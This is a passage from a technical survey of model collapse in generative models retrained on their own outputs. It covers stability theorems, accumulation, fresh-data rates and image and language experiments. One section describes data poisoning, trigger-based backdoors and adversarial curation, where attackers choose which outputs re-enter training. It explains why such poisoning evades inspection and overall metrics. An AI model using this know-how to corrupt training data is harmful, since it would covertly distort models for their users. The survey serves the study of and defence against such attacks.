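# Mixing real data into retraining: how far it prevents model collapse, and why it fails against targeted poisoning

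## Retraining loops, model collapse and poisoned data

Model collapse is the progressive loss of variety or accuracy in a generative model that is repeatedly trained on the outputs of its earlier versions. In the worst case, the model produces nearly the same output every time. The standard remedy is to include real data in every round of training. Real data comes from the distribution the model should learn and was not generated by a model. Most research on this remedy assumes that the synthetic part of the training set is a representative sample of the model's output. But on many services, people choose which outputs go back into training, and some of them may want to damage the model.

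A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as sentences, pictures or molecules. The examples come from an unknown probability distribution, p_data. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the examples as probable as possible under the model's distribution, a method called maximum likelihood. Samples from the trained model are called synthetic data.

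Synthetic data often ends up in training sets unintentionally. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found pictures from four earlier image generators in LAION-5B, the web-crawled dataset used to train the image model Stable Diffusion. Other developers add synthetic data on purpose because real data is scarce or, as with medical scans, private.

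### One round of the loop

A retraining loop is repeated training in which each new version of a model learns partly or wholly from outputs of earlier versions. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, describe one round as follows. A developer holds n real items and a model that has already learned from them. The developer draws λn synthetic items from the model, adds them to the n real ones and trains on the union, starting from the current parameters and not from scratch. The resulting model supplies the synthetic items for the next round. Each update looks for the parameters that maximise

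(average log-probability of the real items) + λ × (average log-probability of the synthetic items).

The number λ is the synthetic-to-real ratio, and the synthetic share of the training set is λ/(1+λ). With λ = 1 half the data is synthetic, and with λ = 4 the share is 80%. Setting λ to zero amounts to training longer on the real data, while letting λ grow without limit removes real data altogether. (Alemohammad and colleagues use the same letter for something else, the degree to which sampling favours typical outputs over rare ones, so values of λ do not carry over from their work.)

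### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Collapse occurs even in a Gaussian, or bell curve, one of the simplest generative models, which has only a mean μ and a variance σ². Suppose we draw n numbers from the real curve and estimate its mean and variance with the usual unbiased formulas. We then draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and fit again. As we repeat this, the variance shrinks to zero, even though the formulas are right on average and the model can represent the true curve.

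Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) explain why in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. Each refit multiplies the current variance by a random factor (a chi-squared variable with n−1 degrees of freedom, divided by n−1). This factor averages exactly 1, so the variance averaged over many hypothetical runs stays the same. In a single run, however, the variance tends to shrink because the factors multiply. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value, and after thousands of such pairs almost nothing remains. The average holds steady only because a very few runs reach enormous variances. With probability 1, the variance in any given run shrinks to zero, leaving a model that always produces the same number.

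The same work puts a limit on how long this takes. After k rounds, the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds some small value ε is at most

(σ₀/ε) · exp(−k/(4n−1)),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation at the start. For n = 100, this guarantees with 95% probability that the curve has lost nine tenths of its spread after about 2,100 rounds. A typical run gets there much sooner, after some 460, since the logarithm of the variance falls by roughly 1/(n−1) a round. Either way the number of rounds grows in proportion to n. Suresh and colleagues conclude that with the very large samples of real training, collapse from this cause alone could be very slow.

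The cause is uncorrected sampling error. Each round is fitted to the previous curve rather than the original, so if round five happens to produce too few extreme values, round six is fitted to that shortage. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also identifies the new randomness in each round as the main cause, and shows the effect of increasing the sample size. If the first round uses n samples and each later round uses twice as many as the one before, the expected squared errors in estimating the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian add up to 1/n + 1/2n + 1/4n + ..., which never exceeds 2/n, but doubling the data indefinitely is expensive.

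Words vanish in a similar way. A word missing from one round's sample has probability zero in the next model, so no later round can bring it back. Rare words disappear first. For a model that only counts word frequencies, Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with c occurrences in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−c/k). A word that occurs ten times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting ten rounds, but its guaranteed chance of lasting a hundred is only about 10%.

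Each refit also moves the Gaussian's mean by a random step. After k rounds, the mean's expected squared distance from the true mean is kσ₀²/n, which grows without limit. This drift is a separate failure from the loss of spread, though Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that readers easily confuse the two. The drift, not the loss of spread, moves the fitted curve arbitrarily far from the real one in expectation.

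### The first studies

The term model collapse comes from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who described the effect in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*. Their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguishes an early stage, in which the model loses the tails of the distribution (its rare cases), from a late stage, in which the learned distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. They trace the process to three errors that compound. The main one comes from finite sampling, and the others come from the limited range of distributions a model can express and from imperfect training procedures.

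Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on real text from the wikitext2 dataset, which lowered its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 115 to 34. The model then went through the whole dataset in blocks of 64 tokens, predicting the next block each time, and they trained the next generation on these predictions. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Average performance declined less than this example suggests. In the preprint's version of the experiment, as Schaeffer and colleagues read it, perplexity rose at first and then settled about 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, degradation was minor. The work that made model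 collapse famous therefore also contained some evidence that keeping real data helps, though only for a small model over a few generations.

In July 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues posted a study of image models. They argued that quality or diversity must decline unless each generation of models receives enough fresh real data, and they named this decline Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease.

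Researchers have since used the word "collapse" loosely. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 publications, including any rise in error, error that grows without bound, vanishing variance, and the disappearance of rare cases. Alemohammad and colleagues published a curve in which error rises and then levels off, and they called this collapse. A later group took the plateau as a sign that collapse had not happened. The two groups disagreed about the word, not the data, and many claims that real data does or does not "prevent collapse" also depend on which definition is used.

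### Ways of adding real data

The Gaussian example discards all earlier data after each round. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes loss of variance under that rule as inevitable, whatever the model's capacity. Developers have several alternatives, which differ in what happens to the real data over time.

| Rule | Training set in a later round | Real share |
|---|---|---|
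| Replace everything | Synthetic items only | Zero |
| Keep a fixed real set | The same real items every time, plus synthetic items | Constant at 1/(1+λ) |
| Add fresh real data | Newly collected real items, plus synthetic items | Constant at 1/(1+λ) |
| Accumulate everything | The original real items, plus all synthetic items so far | Falls towards zero |

Alemohammad and colleagues introduced the fixed and fresh variants as the "synthetic augmentation loop" and the "fresh data loop". Their synthetic items may come from any earlier model, whereas *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) takes them only from the latest one. With the same λ, both variants use the same proportion of real data, but a fresh supply adds new information and a fixed set does not. A fixed set has sampling error, so if it lacks some rare kind of picture, reusing the set will never supply it, while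 collecting new data eventually will.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue for studying accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, because nobody deletes the existing internet when a new model comes out and training sets have grown. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. But computing budgets may not grow as fast as the accumulated data, so Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) add a compromise in *Collapse or Thrive?*, in which all data accumulates but each model trains on a random subset of constant size.

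In the Gaussian example with accumulated data, the t-th batch of n samples makes up only about 1/t of the pool, so its sampling error moves the fitted mean by about 1/t as much as it would under replacement. The squared errors then add up to roughly (1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which converges to π²/(6n). Kazdan and colleagues show that the expected variance converges to exactly σ₀² · sin(π/√n)/(π/√n), which for n = 100 is about 98% of the original variance, and that the expected squared error of the mean converges to the remaining 2%. The real data's share of the pool shrinks toward zero, but the early batches still keep the fit close to the original distribution. For more complex models, stability theorems need further conditions on λ and on the quality of the first model.

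### Curation

The synthetic items discussed so far have been random samples, but in practice people often select them. The image service Midjourney generates four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images, contains only pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from images that users preferred.

Selection of this kind, by people or by a scoring model, is curation. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe it with two quantities. The choice size K is the number of outputs a chooser sees at once, four in the Midjourney case. The reward r(x) is a number that expresses how much the chooser likes output x. The chooser picks x_k from the K outputs on display with probability

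e^{r(x_k)} / (e^{r(x_1)} + … + e^{r(x_K)}).

If all four pictures have equal reward, each wins a quarter of the time. If one picture's reward is raised by 1, it wins about 48% of the time, and if it is raised by 3, it wins 87%. Under this rule, one round of selection can multiply an output's frequency by at most K, so a small choice size limits how fast preferences change the data. But the limit applies to each round separately, and the effects of successive rounds compound.

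Even entirely honest curation limits how well real data can keep a model close to the real distribution. A model that already matched that distribution would on average stay there without curation, but curation moves it towards what choosers like, and the real data in the training set pulls it only part of the way back. Some developers also use a verifier, a person or model outside the loop that accepts or rejects synthetic items before training. A verifier can reject every item, whereas a chooser in the model of Ferbach and colleagues always picks something, even when all K outputs are bad.

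### Poisoned data and hostile choosers

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change the resulting model. According to the OECD, the US standards agency NIST sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. Poisoning mostly concerns availability and integrity.

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, tries to make the model worse overall, which takes a large change to the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examines, for instance, how an attacker who controls 1% of the training data might raise the error rate by 10%. Targeted poisoning aims at one particular change and, according to the same paper, needs less control over the training set. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that targeted attacks leave general performance intact, so the system appears to work normally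 to most users. In the extreme case, a backdoor, the model misbehaves only when a trigger is present, such as a bright sticker in a photograph. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) therefore treats backdoors as a special kind of targeted poisoning. These definitions come largely from work on classifiers, where the chosen change is a wrong label. In a generative model, it might be a false statement about a company or repeated recommendations of one product.

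In adversarial curation, an attacker uses the service like anyone else and, from the K outputs displayed, picks the one that will push the model away from what honest users want. Unlike ordinary poisoning, this does not require the attacker to write or alter training examples. Wei and Zhang (2025) introduced this threat in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, with a scenario in which a company learns people's tastes from its own customers, then pays users to choose against those tastes on a rival's platform. The malicious share φ is the fraction of choices that malicious users make.

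In adversarial curation, attackers choose which of a model's outputs enter the retraining data. They have less freedom than attackers who write their own data, because they can make existing outputs more common but cannot introduce a trigger phrase that the model never produces. However, they are harder to catch by inspecting the data, since every item they add is a genuine model output that may look normal, and the harm comes from the proportions. Adversarial curation can be used for general sabotage, as in Wei and Zhang's scenario, or to make a specific change in what the model produces.

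### Three aims for the defence

Adding real data could succeed or fail in three respects, each with its own measurements.

Variety means that the model still produces the range of things found in the real data, including rare ones. For the Gaussian, variance measures variety. For image models, researchers often measure it with recall, which is roughly the fraction of the real range that the generated images cover.

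Staying close to the real distribution is a stricter requirement than keeping its spread, because a Gaussian can keep its full spread while its mean drifts far from the truth. One measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which gives the distance between two distributions in units called nats and is zero when they are identical. For images, the usual measure is the FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Lower values are better on both measures.

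The third aim is to keep an attacker's chosen change out of the model, and a model can fail at this while scoring well on the other two. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one prompt out of ten thousand, and the model's answers to those prompts diverge from honest answers by 5 nats, which makes a typical honest answer about 150 times less likely than it should be. If the model matches the real distribution exactly on all other prompts, its overall KL divergence from that distribution is only 0.0005 nats. Detecting the change requires testing the model on prompts that contain the phrase.

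## What theory proves about real data in an undisturbed loop

Theorems about retraining loops describe what happens when a developer repeats an update like Bertrand and colleagues' many times and nobody interferes. After a small error, the model may return to a good fit, drift away from it, or settle somewhere in between.

### The best model as a resting point

Bertrand and colleagues first remove sampling error by assuming unlimited real and synthetic data. The best model, θ*, is then the set of parameters that gives real data the highest average log-probability. Retraining a model at θ* leaves its parameters unchanged for any value of λ. By definition, θ* maximises the average log-probability of real data, and it also does so for its own samples, because no other distribution gives them a higher average log-probability.

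In practice a model never sits exactly at θ*, so what matters is whether small errors shrink or grow. The easiest case is a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. When a developer trains it on mixed data, it reproduces the mixture:

p_next = [1/(1+λ)] · p_data + [λ/(1+λ)] · p_now.

Subtracting p_data from both sides shows that each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real distribution by λ/(1+λ), which is the synthetic share. The gap halves every round if half the data is synthetic, and shrinks by a fifth if 80% is. With unlimited samples and a model of unlimited flexibility, any constant share of real data is enough to shrink the gap toward zero.

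Real models have limited flexibility, and Theorem 1 of Bertrand and colleagues covers them. It states that a model that starts close enough to θ* returns to it if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

The constant ε is the Wasserstein distance between the best model's distribution and the real one, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. It is zero only if this type of model can match the real data exactly. The constant α measures the curvature of the peak at θ*, or how sharply the average log-probability of real data falls as the parameters move away from this best setting, in the direction where it falls least. The constant L is the maximum rate at which this curvature can change as the data item changes. The product Lε therefore limits how far the curvature computed from synthetic data can differ from the curvature computed from real data. The proof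 also requires Lε/α, which is this limit as a fraction of α, to be below 1.

Suppose Lε/α = 0.2. The condition becomes 1.2λ < 0.5, so λ can be at most about 0.42, which means up to 29% of the training data can be synthetic. The theorem also shows that each round near θ* multiplies the remaining distance by at most x/(1−x), where x = λ(1 + Lε/α). At λ = 0.25, x is 0.3, so each round shrinks the distance to at most 43% of its previous value.

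The theorem applies only to models that start within some unspecified distance of θ*. A developer therefore has to begin with a model already well trained on real data, and a poor first model might settle somewhere else. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that breaks it, such as one with λ = 1, may still be stable. The only necessary condition that Bertrand and colleagues establish is that λ must be finite, because a Gaussian refitted purely to its own samples collapses. Their theorem does not determine the outcome for finite values of λ above 0.42.

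### How much synthetic data the loop tolerates

Ferbach and colleagues narrowed that gap. The proof of Bertrand and colleagues can never allow a synthetic share above one third, even for a model type that fits the data perfectly, since λ has to stay below 1/2. Theorem 2.2 of Ferbach and colleagues keeps the same assumptions, including Lε < α, but requires only

λ < α/(2Lε).

With Lε/α = 0.2, λ can now be as high as 2.5, so up to 71% of the data can be synthetic. Both limits apply to the same hypothetical model and differ only because the proofs differ.

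The new bound on the shrinking factor shows where the gain comes from:

λ(1 + Lε/α) / [1 + λ(1 − Lε/α)].

When Lε is less than α, samples from a model at θ* also produce a peak there, so synthetic data helps to hold the model in place. The new denominator includes this effect. In the older bound, synthetic data only makes the denominator smaller, as though it could only flatten the peak. At λ = 1, which the older theorem does not cover, the new factor is 1.2/1.8, or two thirds. As ε approaches zero, the limit on λ disappears and the factor becomes λ/(1+λ), the same as for the perfectly flexible model.

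Ferbach and colleagues state their result for distributions instead of parameters. The KL divergence from the best model falls exponentially, at the square of this factor. The loop converges to the best model of its type rather than the real distribution, so real data cannot remove whatever error that model has. The result is still local. L and α are hard to measure for a large neural network, so the figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and neither theorem gives a developer a safe value of λ for a particular system.

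Both theorems assume unlimited samples, and a second theorem by Bertrand and colleagues relaxes this. If ρ is the shrinking factor, the distance from θ* after t rounds is, with high probability, at most

(training error + sampling error) · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ) + ρᵗ · (starting distance).

The sampling error is proportional to 1/√n, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly with the number of rounds. The starting error fades, but each round adds a new one, and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1−ρ). The lasting error can therefore be twice that of a single round at ρ = 0.5 and ten times as large at ρ = 0.9, so a loop close to its stability limit can be stable but still rather inaccurate. For this result, Bertrand and colleagues have to assume that one round on n items gives a result close to that of a round on unlimited data, which they acknowledge is a fairly strong assumption.

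They conclude from this, unlike Alemohammad and colleagues, that a fixed set of real data can keep the loop stable without any fresh supply. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the theorem keeps the model near θ* but, for a fixed n, allows an error that persists unless fresh real data is added.

### Keeping everything

In the loops described so far, developers discard the synthetic data from earlier rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove what happens when developers keep it, using linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y from d input features. The true rule is y = x·w* plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T real examples. In each later round, the current model relabels the same T inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from all the labels so far, including the real ones.

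As with the mean of the accumulated Gaussian, the noise of round i moves the estimate by only 1/i as much as it would alone. The expected squared error after k rounds is

[σ²d/(T−d−1)] · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

and the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When each round's labels replace the earlier ones, the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so the error after 100 rounds is 100 times that of the first model.

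Accumulation also enlarges the training set, but that growth alone does not explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this with a training set that grows just as fast but contains only new synthetic labels. Its error is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches about 5.2 after 100 rounds and has no upper limit. A purely synthetic loop must grow faster to keep its error bounded. In simulations of such loops, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports total collapse when the sample grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and a bounded error when it grows with the square of that number. Keeping the old data keeps the error bounded with far fewer new items.

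Regression is a limited test, because the inputs remain real throughout and the model invents only the labels. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a similar result for models that generate whole items by maximum likelihood. Each round adds n samples from the latest model to the pool, and nobody collects new real data, so after T rounds the real share has dropped to about 1/T. With probability at least 1−δ, the error in the parameters still stays below

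C · √(log(4d/δ)/n),

where d is the number of parameters and C depends on the model type. The number of rounds does not appear in this bound. It enters only through a requirement that n grow with a power of the logarithm of T, so even very long loops need only modestly larger batches.

The theorem has three main conditions. Log-probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, every change in the parameters must noticeably change the distribution, and all models in the family must assign nonzero probability to the same items. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly meet such conditions, at least approximately. The second condition is the most doubtful for large networks, because many different parameter settings can produce the same outputs.

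Some conditions of this sort are unavoidable. Barzilai and Shamir construct families of distributions that can be estimated well from real data, but for which models collapse under accumulation. For any sample size n, they find a family where the first model is excellent but the second is badly wrong with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, even though the training set still contains all the original data. They also construct a single family for which models eventually collapse at every sample size. These families are artificial, and nothing suggests that language or image models behave like them, but they show that keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse.

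Even in well-behaved cases, accumulating data without adding new real data limits the error but doesn't reduce it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove this for a Gaussian with any number of dimensions in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. If every batch after the first is synthetic, the expected squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times that of the first model.

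### Fresh real data and the speed of learning

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) analyse a loop closer to the open web. In every round, the developer adds new real items and new output from the latest model to the pool, then trains on all of it, without needing to know which items are real. Real items make up a constant share, a, of each new batch.

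Their theorem does not depend on a particular kind of model. It assumes that the learner, given n purely real items, would reach an error of at most a constant times n^(−p), where p is the baseline learning rate. For many simple estimators p is 0.5, which means that four times as much data halves the error. The theorem also requires a measure of error under which a mixture of two distributions is no further from the truth than the average of the two. Total variation and Wasserstein distance both qualify. Under these assumptions, the error after t rounds falls at least as fast as

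t^(−min(p, a)),

apart from a logarithmic factor when p and a are equal.

Estimating a Gaussian mean shows where the exponent a comes from. At round t, a new batch makes up about 1/t of the pool. On average, the synthetic part of the batch has the same error as the current model, so it doesn't change that error. The real part, a fraction a of the batch, is centred on the true mean, so the batch removes about a/t of the existing error. Over many rounds, the product of the factors (1 − a/t) shrinks like t^(−a). Early errors disappear slowly because the model keeps adding copies of them to the pool.

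If p is 0.5 and the real share of each batch, a, is more than half, the learner improves at its normal rate, and halving the error takes four times as many rounds. At a = 0.25, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. At a = 0.1 it takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many, and at a = 0.05 about a million times as many. A loop can therefore make almost no visible progress even when theory guarantees that it converges.

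Wang and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the error. For the Gaussian mean, Turgeman and Tirer derive the exact rate at which the error shrinks, and it matches the rate in that limit, including the switch when half of each batch is synthetic. They measure squared error and report that halving it at a = 0.1 takes 32 times as much data. Halving the unsquared distance, which Wang and colleagues use, takes about 1,000 times as much. When synthetic data dominates, the error can rise before it falls. In Turgeman and Tirer's example, which starts with 20 real items and adds 10 items a round, the squared error first grows by 25% if 90% of each batch is synthetic.

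Their calculations also show how much accuracy is lost by including synthetic items. When each batch is 90% synthetic, a pool of a million items contains about 100,000 real ones, but the estimate of the mean is only as accurate as one from roughly 100 real items. A developer who could identify and discard the synthetic items would recover the lost accuracy. In this setting, real data prevents collapse, but the synthetic data only slows the estimate's improvement. If synthetic items are a minority of each batch, the loss is limited to a constant factor, so identifying them is much less useful.

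The error can go to zero even if the real share declines over time, provided it declines slowly enough. Turgeman and Tirer multiply the real share of each round's new batch by that batch's share of the pool, and prove that the error goes to zero if and only if these products add up to infinity over all rounds. With batches of equal size, a real share that declines like 1/log t is just enough, but with 1/√t the error levels off above zero.

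These results assume that the real data represents what the developer wants the model to learn. A corollary by Wang and colleagues shows that if the real items always come from the same biased source, the loop converges to the biased distribution as fast as it would otherwise converge to the true one. A medical image collection that contains too few patients from one group will produce a model that underrepresents that group, no matter how much real data each round includes. Better data collection can correct this. If the bias of the incoming data declines like t^(−q), the error falls like t^(−min(p, q, a)), so the slowest of the three processes determines the rate.

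### Strong model collapse

These theorems seem to contradict Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who conclude that even 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse. They study a single round of linear regression. The real examples follow one rule, and the synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs but follow a slightly wrong rule. The average squared difference between the two rules' predictions is c². If s is the synthetic share, n the total number of examples and d the number of features, the squared error of the fitted model is approximately

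σ²d/n + s²c².

More data reduces only the first term. The second arises because the fitted rule lies a fraction s of the way from the true rule to the wrong one, and a larger sample with the same mix of real and synthetic data does not change that. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem either, because the best weight for them goes to zero as n grows, which amounts to discarding them.

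Dohmatob and colleagues define collapse as the point at which more data stops helping, so a constant error counts, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit. The size of the constant error also matters. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a synthetic share of 1% leaves a lasting squared error of 0.0001. Sampling error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per feature, and until then more data helps almost as much as usual. At a synthetic share of 50%, the lasting error is 0.25, and sampling error falls to that level at only four examples per feature.

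The assumptions differ even more than the definitions. In the regression of Dohmatob and colleagues, the wrong rule stays equally wrong however much data the developer collects. In a retraining loop, the synthetic data comes from a model that itself learned from real data, so its mistakes shrink as the samples grow. Dohmatob and colleagues examine this case as well. If each round mixes real data with output from the latest model, the squared error follows

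(new error) = σ²d/n + s² · (old error),

and after enough rounds it settles at σ²d/n divided by (1 − s²). With half synthetic data, that is 1.33 times the error of an equally large, purely real sample. With 90% it is about 5.3 times. In both cases more data helps again. The unsquared error shrinks by the factor s each round, just like the gap in the perfectly flexible model. So the mathematics of the two camps agrees once both describe the same loop. Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that developers can run such a loop in practice, since it needs a large supply of real data, many rounds of training, and a reliable way to tell real items from synthetic ones.

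The order of training also matters. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model after each example or small batch. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, an error proportional to s² remains, as in *Strong Model Collapse*. If the model sees all the synthetic examples before the real ones, the lasting error disappears, because the synthetic data affects only the starting point of the real stage and enough real examples erase its influence. A good starting point can even make this schedule better than training on the same real examples alone, depending on how many synthetic labels there are and how wrong and noisy they are.

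Which result applies to a developer depends on where its synthetic data comes from. A company that retrains its own model on that model's latest output is close to the loops that Bertrand and colleagues study. A company that collects text from old models or other developers' models is closer to the fixed mismatch that Dohmatob and colleagues study, because its own real data will never correct those models' errors.

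### Networks of models

Models on the web also train on one another's output. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the single-model theorems to networks of models. Each model i has its own real data and its own synthetic-to-real ratio λᵢ. The weight wᵢⱼ is the proportion of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j, and each model's weights add up to 1.

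Each model also has an amplification factor

βᵢ = λᵢMᵢ / [αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ)],

where Mᵢ measures how strongly a small change in a supplying model affects the training of model i. The other constants play the same roles as before, though εᵢ now measures the distance from the real data of model i to the output of its most distant supplier. The network returns to its resting point after a small disturbance if the matrix with entries βᵢwᵢⱼ has a spectral radius below 1. This number is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it describes how much a disturbance grows per round in the long run. For a single model, setting M = α + Lε gives back the limit λ < α/(2Lε).

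Stability depends on how much a disturbance grows as it travels round a closed path in the network. Suppose two models learn only from each other's output, and one multiplies a disturbance by 0.5 while the other multiplies it by 1.5. Each trip through both models multiplies the disturbance by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so it dies out even though one model amplifies it. If the larger factor is 2.5, the product is 1.25 and stability is no longer guaranteed. One developer's use of real data can therefore help to stabilise another developer's model, and using too little can cause problems for other models. Wei and colleagues analyse stability around a resting point if one exists, but they do not prove that one always does.

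Even a stable network can settle on the wrong models. It is guaranteed to stay at the best models the developers could train separately only if all developers have the same real distribution and those models produce the same output. Otherwise the models pull one another together. Suppose two developers use equal amounts of real and synthetic data, and each takes half of the synthetic data from its own model and half from the other's. On some measurable feature, the first developer's real data averages +1 and the second's −1. If both models reproduce their training mixtures exactly, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The variance between them is a quarter of that between the real averages, which agrees with a bound that Wei and colleagues prove for networks in which influence runs equally in both directions. Neither model has collapsed, and both receive real data in every round, but each has moved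 halfway towards the average of the two.

### Unselected samples

All these theorems assume that the synthetic data is an unselected sample of a model's output. Bertrand and colleagues and Ferbach and colleagues (in Theorem 2.2) need this assumption because θ* is a resting point only if samples from θ* enter the training set in the proportions in which the model generates them. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the new noise averages to zero, which would fail if someone kept only the labels that were too high. Wang and colleagues rely on a nearly correct model adding nearly correct data to the pool. In Wei and colleagues' networks, the weights determine how much of each model's output the others use, but nobody selects which outputs.

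Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and automated systems select, edit and amplify model outputs before these become training data, but leave those processes to future work. Ferbach and colleagues show that θ* is generally no longer a fixed point of retraining once the synthetic items have been selected.

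## What experiments show about real data in an undisturbed loop

The stability theorems don't give a safe value of λ for a particular system, so researchers have run retraining loops with different ratios and different rules for adding data, and measured how the models changed.

### A fixed set of real images

Bertrand and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, on points that form eight clusters. After 100 rounds of retraining on only its own output, the model produced almost nothing but points near the centre of each cluster. This collapse did not occur when half of the training data was real.

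They then used two sets of real images: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, and FFHQ-64, with 70,000 faces. In each round, they scored as many generated images as the real set contained, then retrained the model on the real set plus λ synthetic images for every real one. Whatever the value of λ, each round of training processed the same number of images, equal to 20 passes through the real set. At λ = 1, the model trained on each real image only about ten times a round, so part of the effect of a higher λ could come from less training on real images.

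Training on synthetic images alone made every model diverge on both datasets. With real data included, the diffusion model EDM stayed stable on CIFAR-10 at every ratio up to λ = 1. On faces, EDM was stable only below about λ = 0.5, or one third synthetic data. The first stability theorem also requires λ to be below 1/2, but nobody measured the theorem's other constants for this model, so the match may be a coincidence. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a loop can be stable above λ = 1/2, as the later theorem of Ferbach and colleagues allows.

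The instability might not be visible in the images. In the sample faces that Bertrand and colleagues published, retraining on half real and half synthetic images (λ = 1) gives about the same visual quality as retraining on real images alone, even though the scores for faces become unstable at a ratio well below that.

### Whether the real data must be fresh

Alemohammad and colleagues compared a fixed set of real data with a fresh supply. Their largest test used 70,000 real faces and StyleGAN2, an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. They trained each new model from scratch on all the real faces plus 70,000 synthetic faces from each earlier model. By the sixth generation the training set contained 350,000 synthetic faces, so λ had risen to 5. FID, recall and precision (the fraction of generated images that resemble real ones) all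 worsened over the generations, but more slowly than in a loop without real faces. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data only delays the decline. The FID also rose for a diffusion model on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, when each generation trained on all the real digits plus 60,000 synthetic ones.

In a test of fresh data, each generation of the digit model trained on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones. Over about 15 generations, the FID settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 or 3,000 digits.

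These image tests do not isolate the effect of freshness, because the fixed loop used 30 times as many real digits per generation as the fresh one, and StyleGAN2 never received fresh faces. A simulation with a 100-dimensional Gaussian allows a more direct comparison. For each loop, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how many real items alone would produce an equally accurate model. With a fixed real set of more than 100 items, adding synthetic items always lowered this number. With fresh real items and unbiased sampling, adding synthetic items appeared always to raise it.

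The difference arises because synthetic items in the fixed loop repeat, with extra noise, what the model has already learned from the same real items, while those in the fresh loop preserve some information from earlier real items that are no longer in the training set. Keeping the old real items would preserve that information more accurately.

Bertrand and colleagues disagree that fresh data is necessary, based on their stability theorem. Their experiments differ from the StyleGAN2 test in ways that favour stability. In their mixed loops, λ never exceeded 1, and each model continued from the previous one's parameters instead of starting from scratch. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as success. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* distinguishes loops whose error levels off above the first model's from loops that avoid the decline altogether. It places the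 fixed-data result of Bertrand and colleagues in the first group and fresh real data in the second. On this evidence, a fixed set of real data can stop errors from growing without limit if the ratio of synthetic to real data is moderate, but a developer who wants the model to keep improving needs new real data.

Wang and colleagues tested how small the share of fresh real data can be. They first simulated loops in one dimension, where they could calculate the distance from the true distribution. For real shares from 10% to 100%, the error fell at roughly the rates their theorem predicts. They then trained a diffusion model on 300 digits a round, with real shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The FID improved steadily at every share except zero, where the model collapsed. The main text reports 300 rounds, but the appendix reports 200. The all-real loop would use up the 60,000 training digits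 in 200 rounds, so running it for 300 would require reusing some.

The theorem assumes training on the whole accumulated pool, but in these image tests each round trained only on the newest batch, and earlier data influenced the model only through its saved parameters. Wang and colleagues argue that the tests are still consistent with the theorem because every item gets the same number of training passes, but a network can forget what it learned from early batches. They also ran no loop with a fixed real set, so the experiment shows that a 25% share of fresh real data was enough for this small model, but not that the real data had to be fresh.

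### Replacing, accumulating and a fixed budget

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation by pretraining sequences of language models. The models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the original text, but avoided it when the researchers added that output to the original text and all earlier output.

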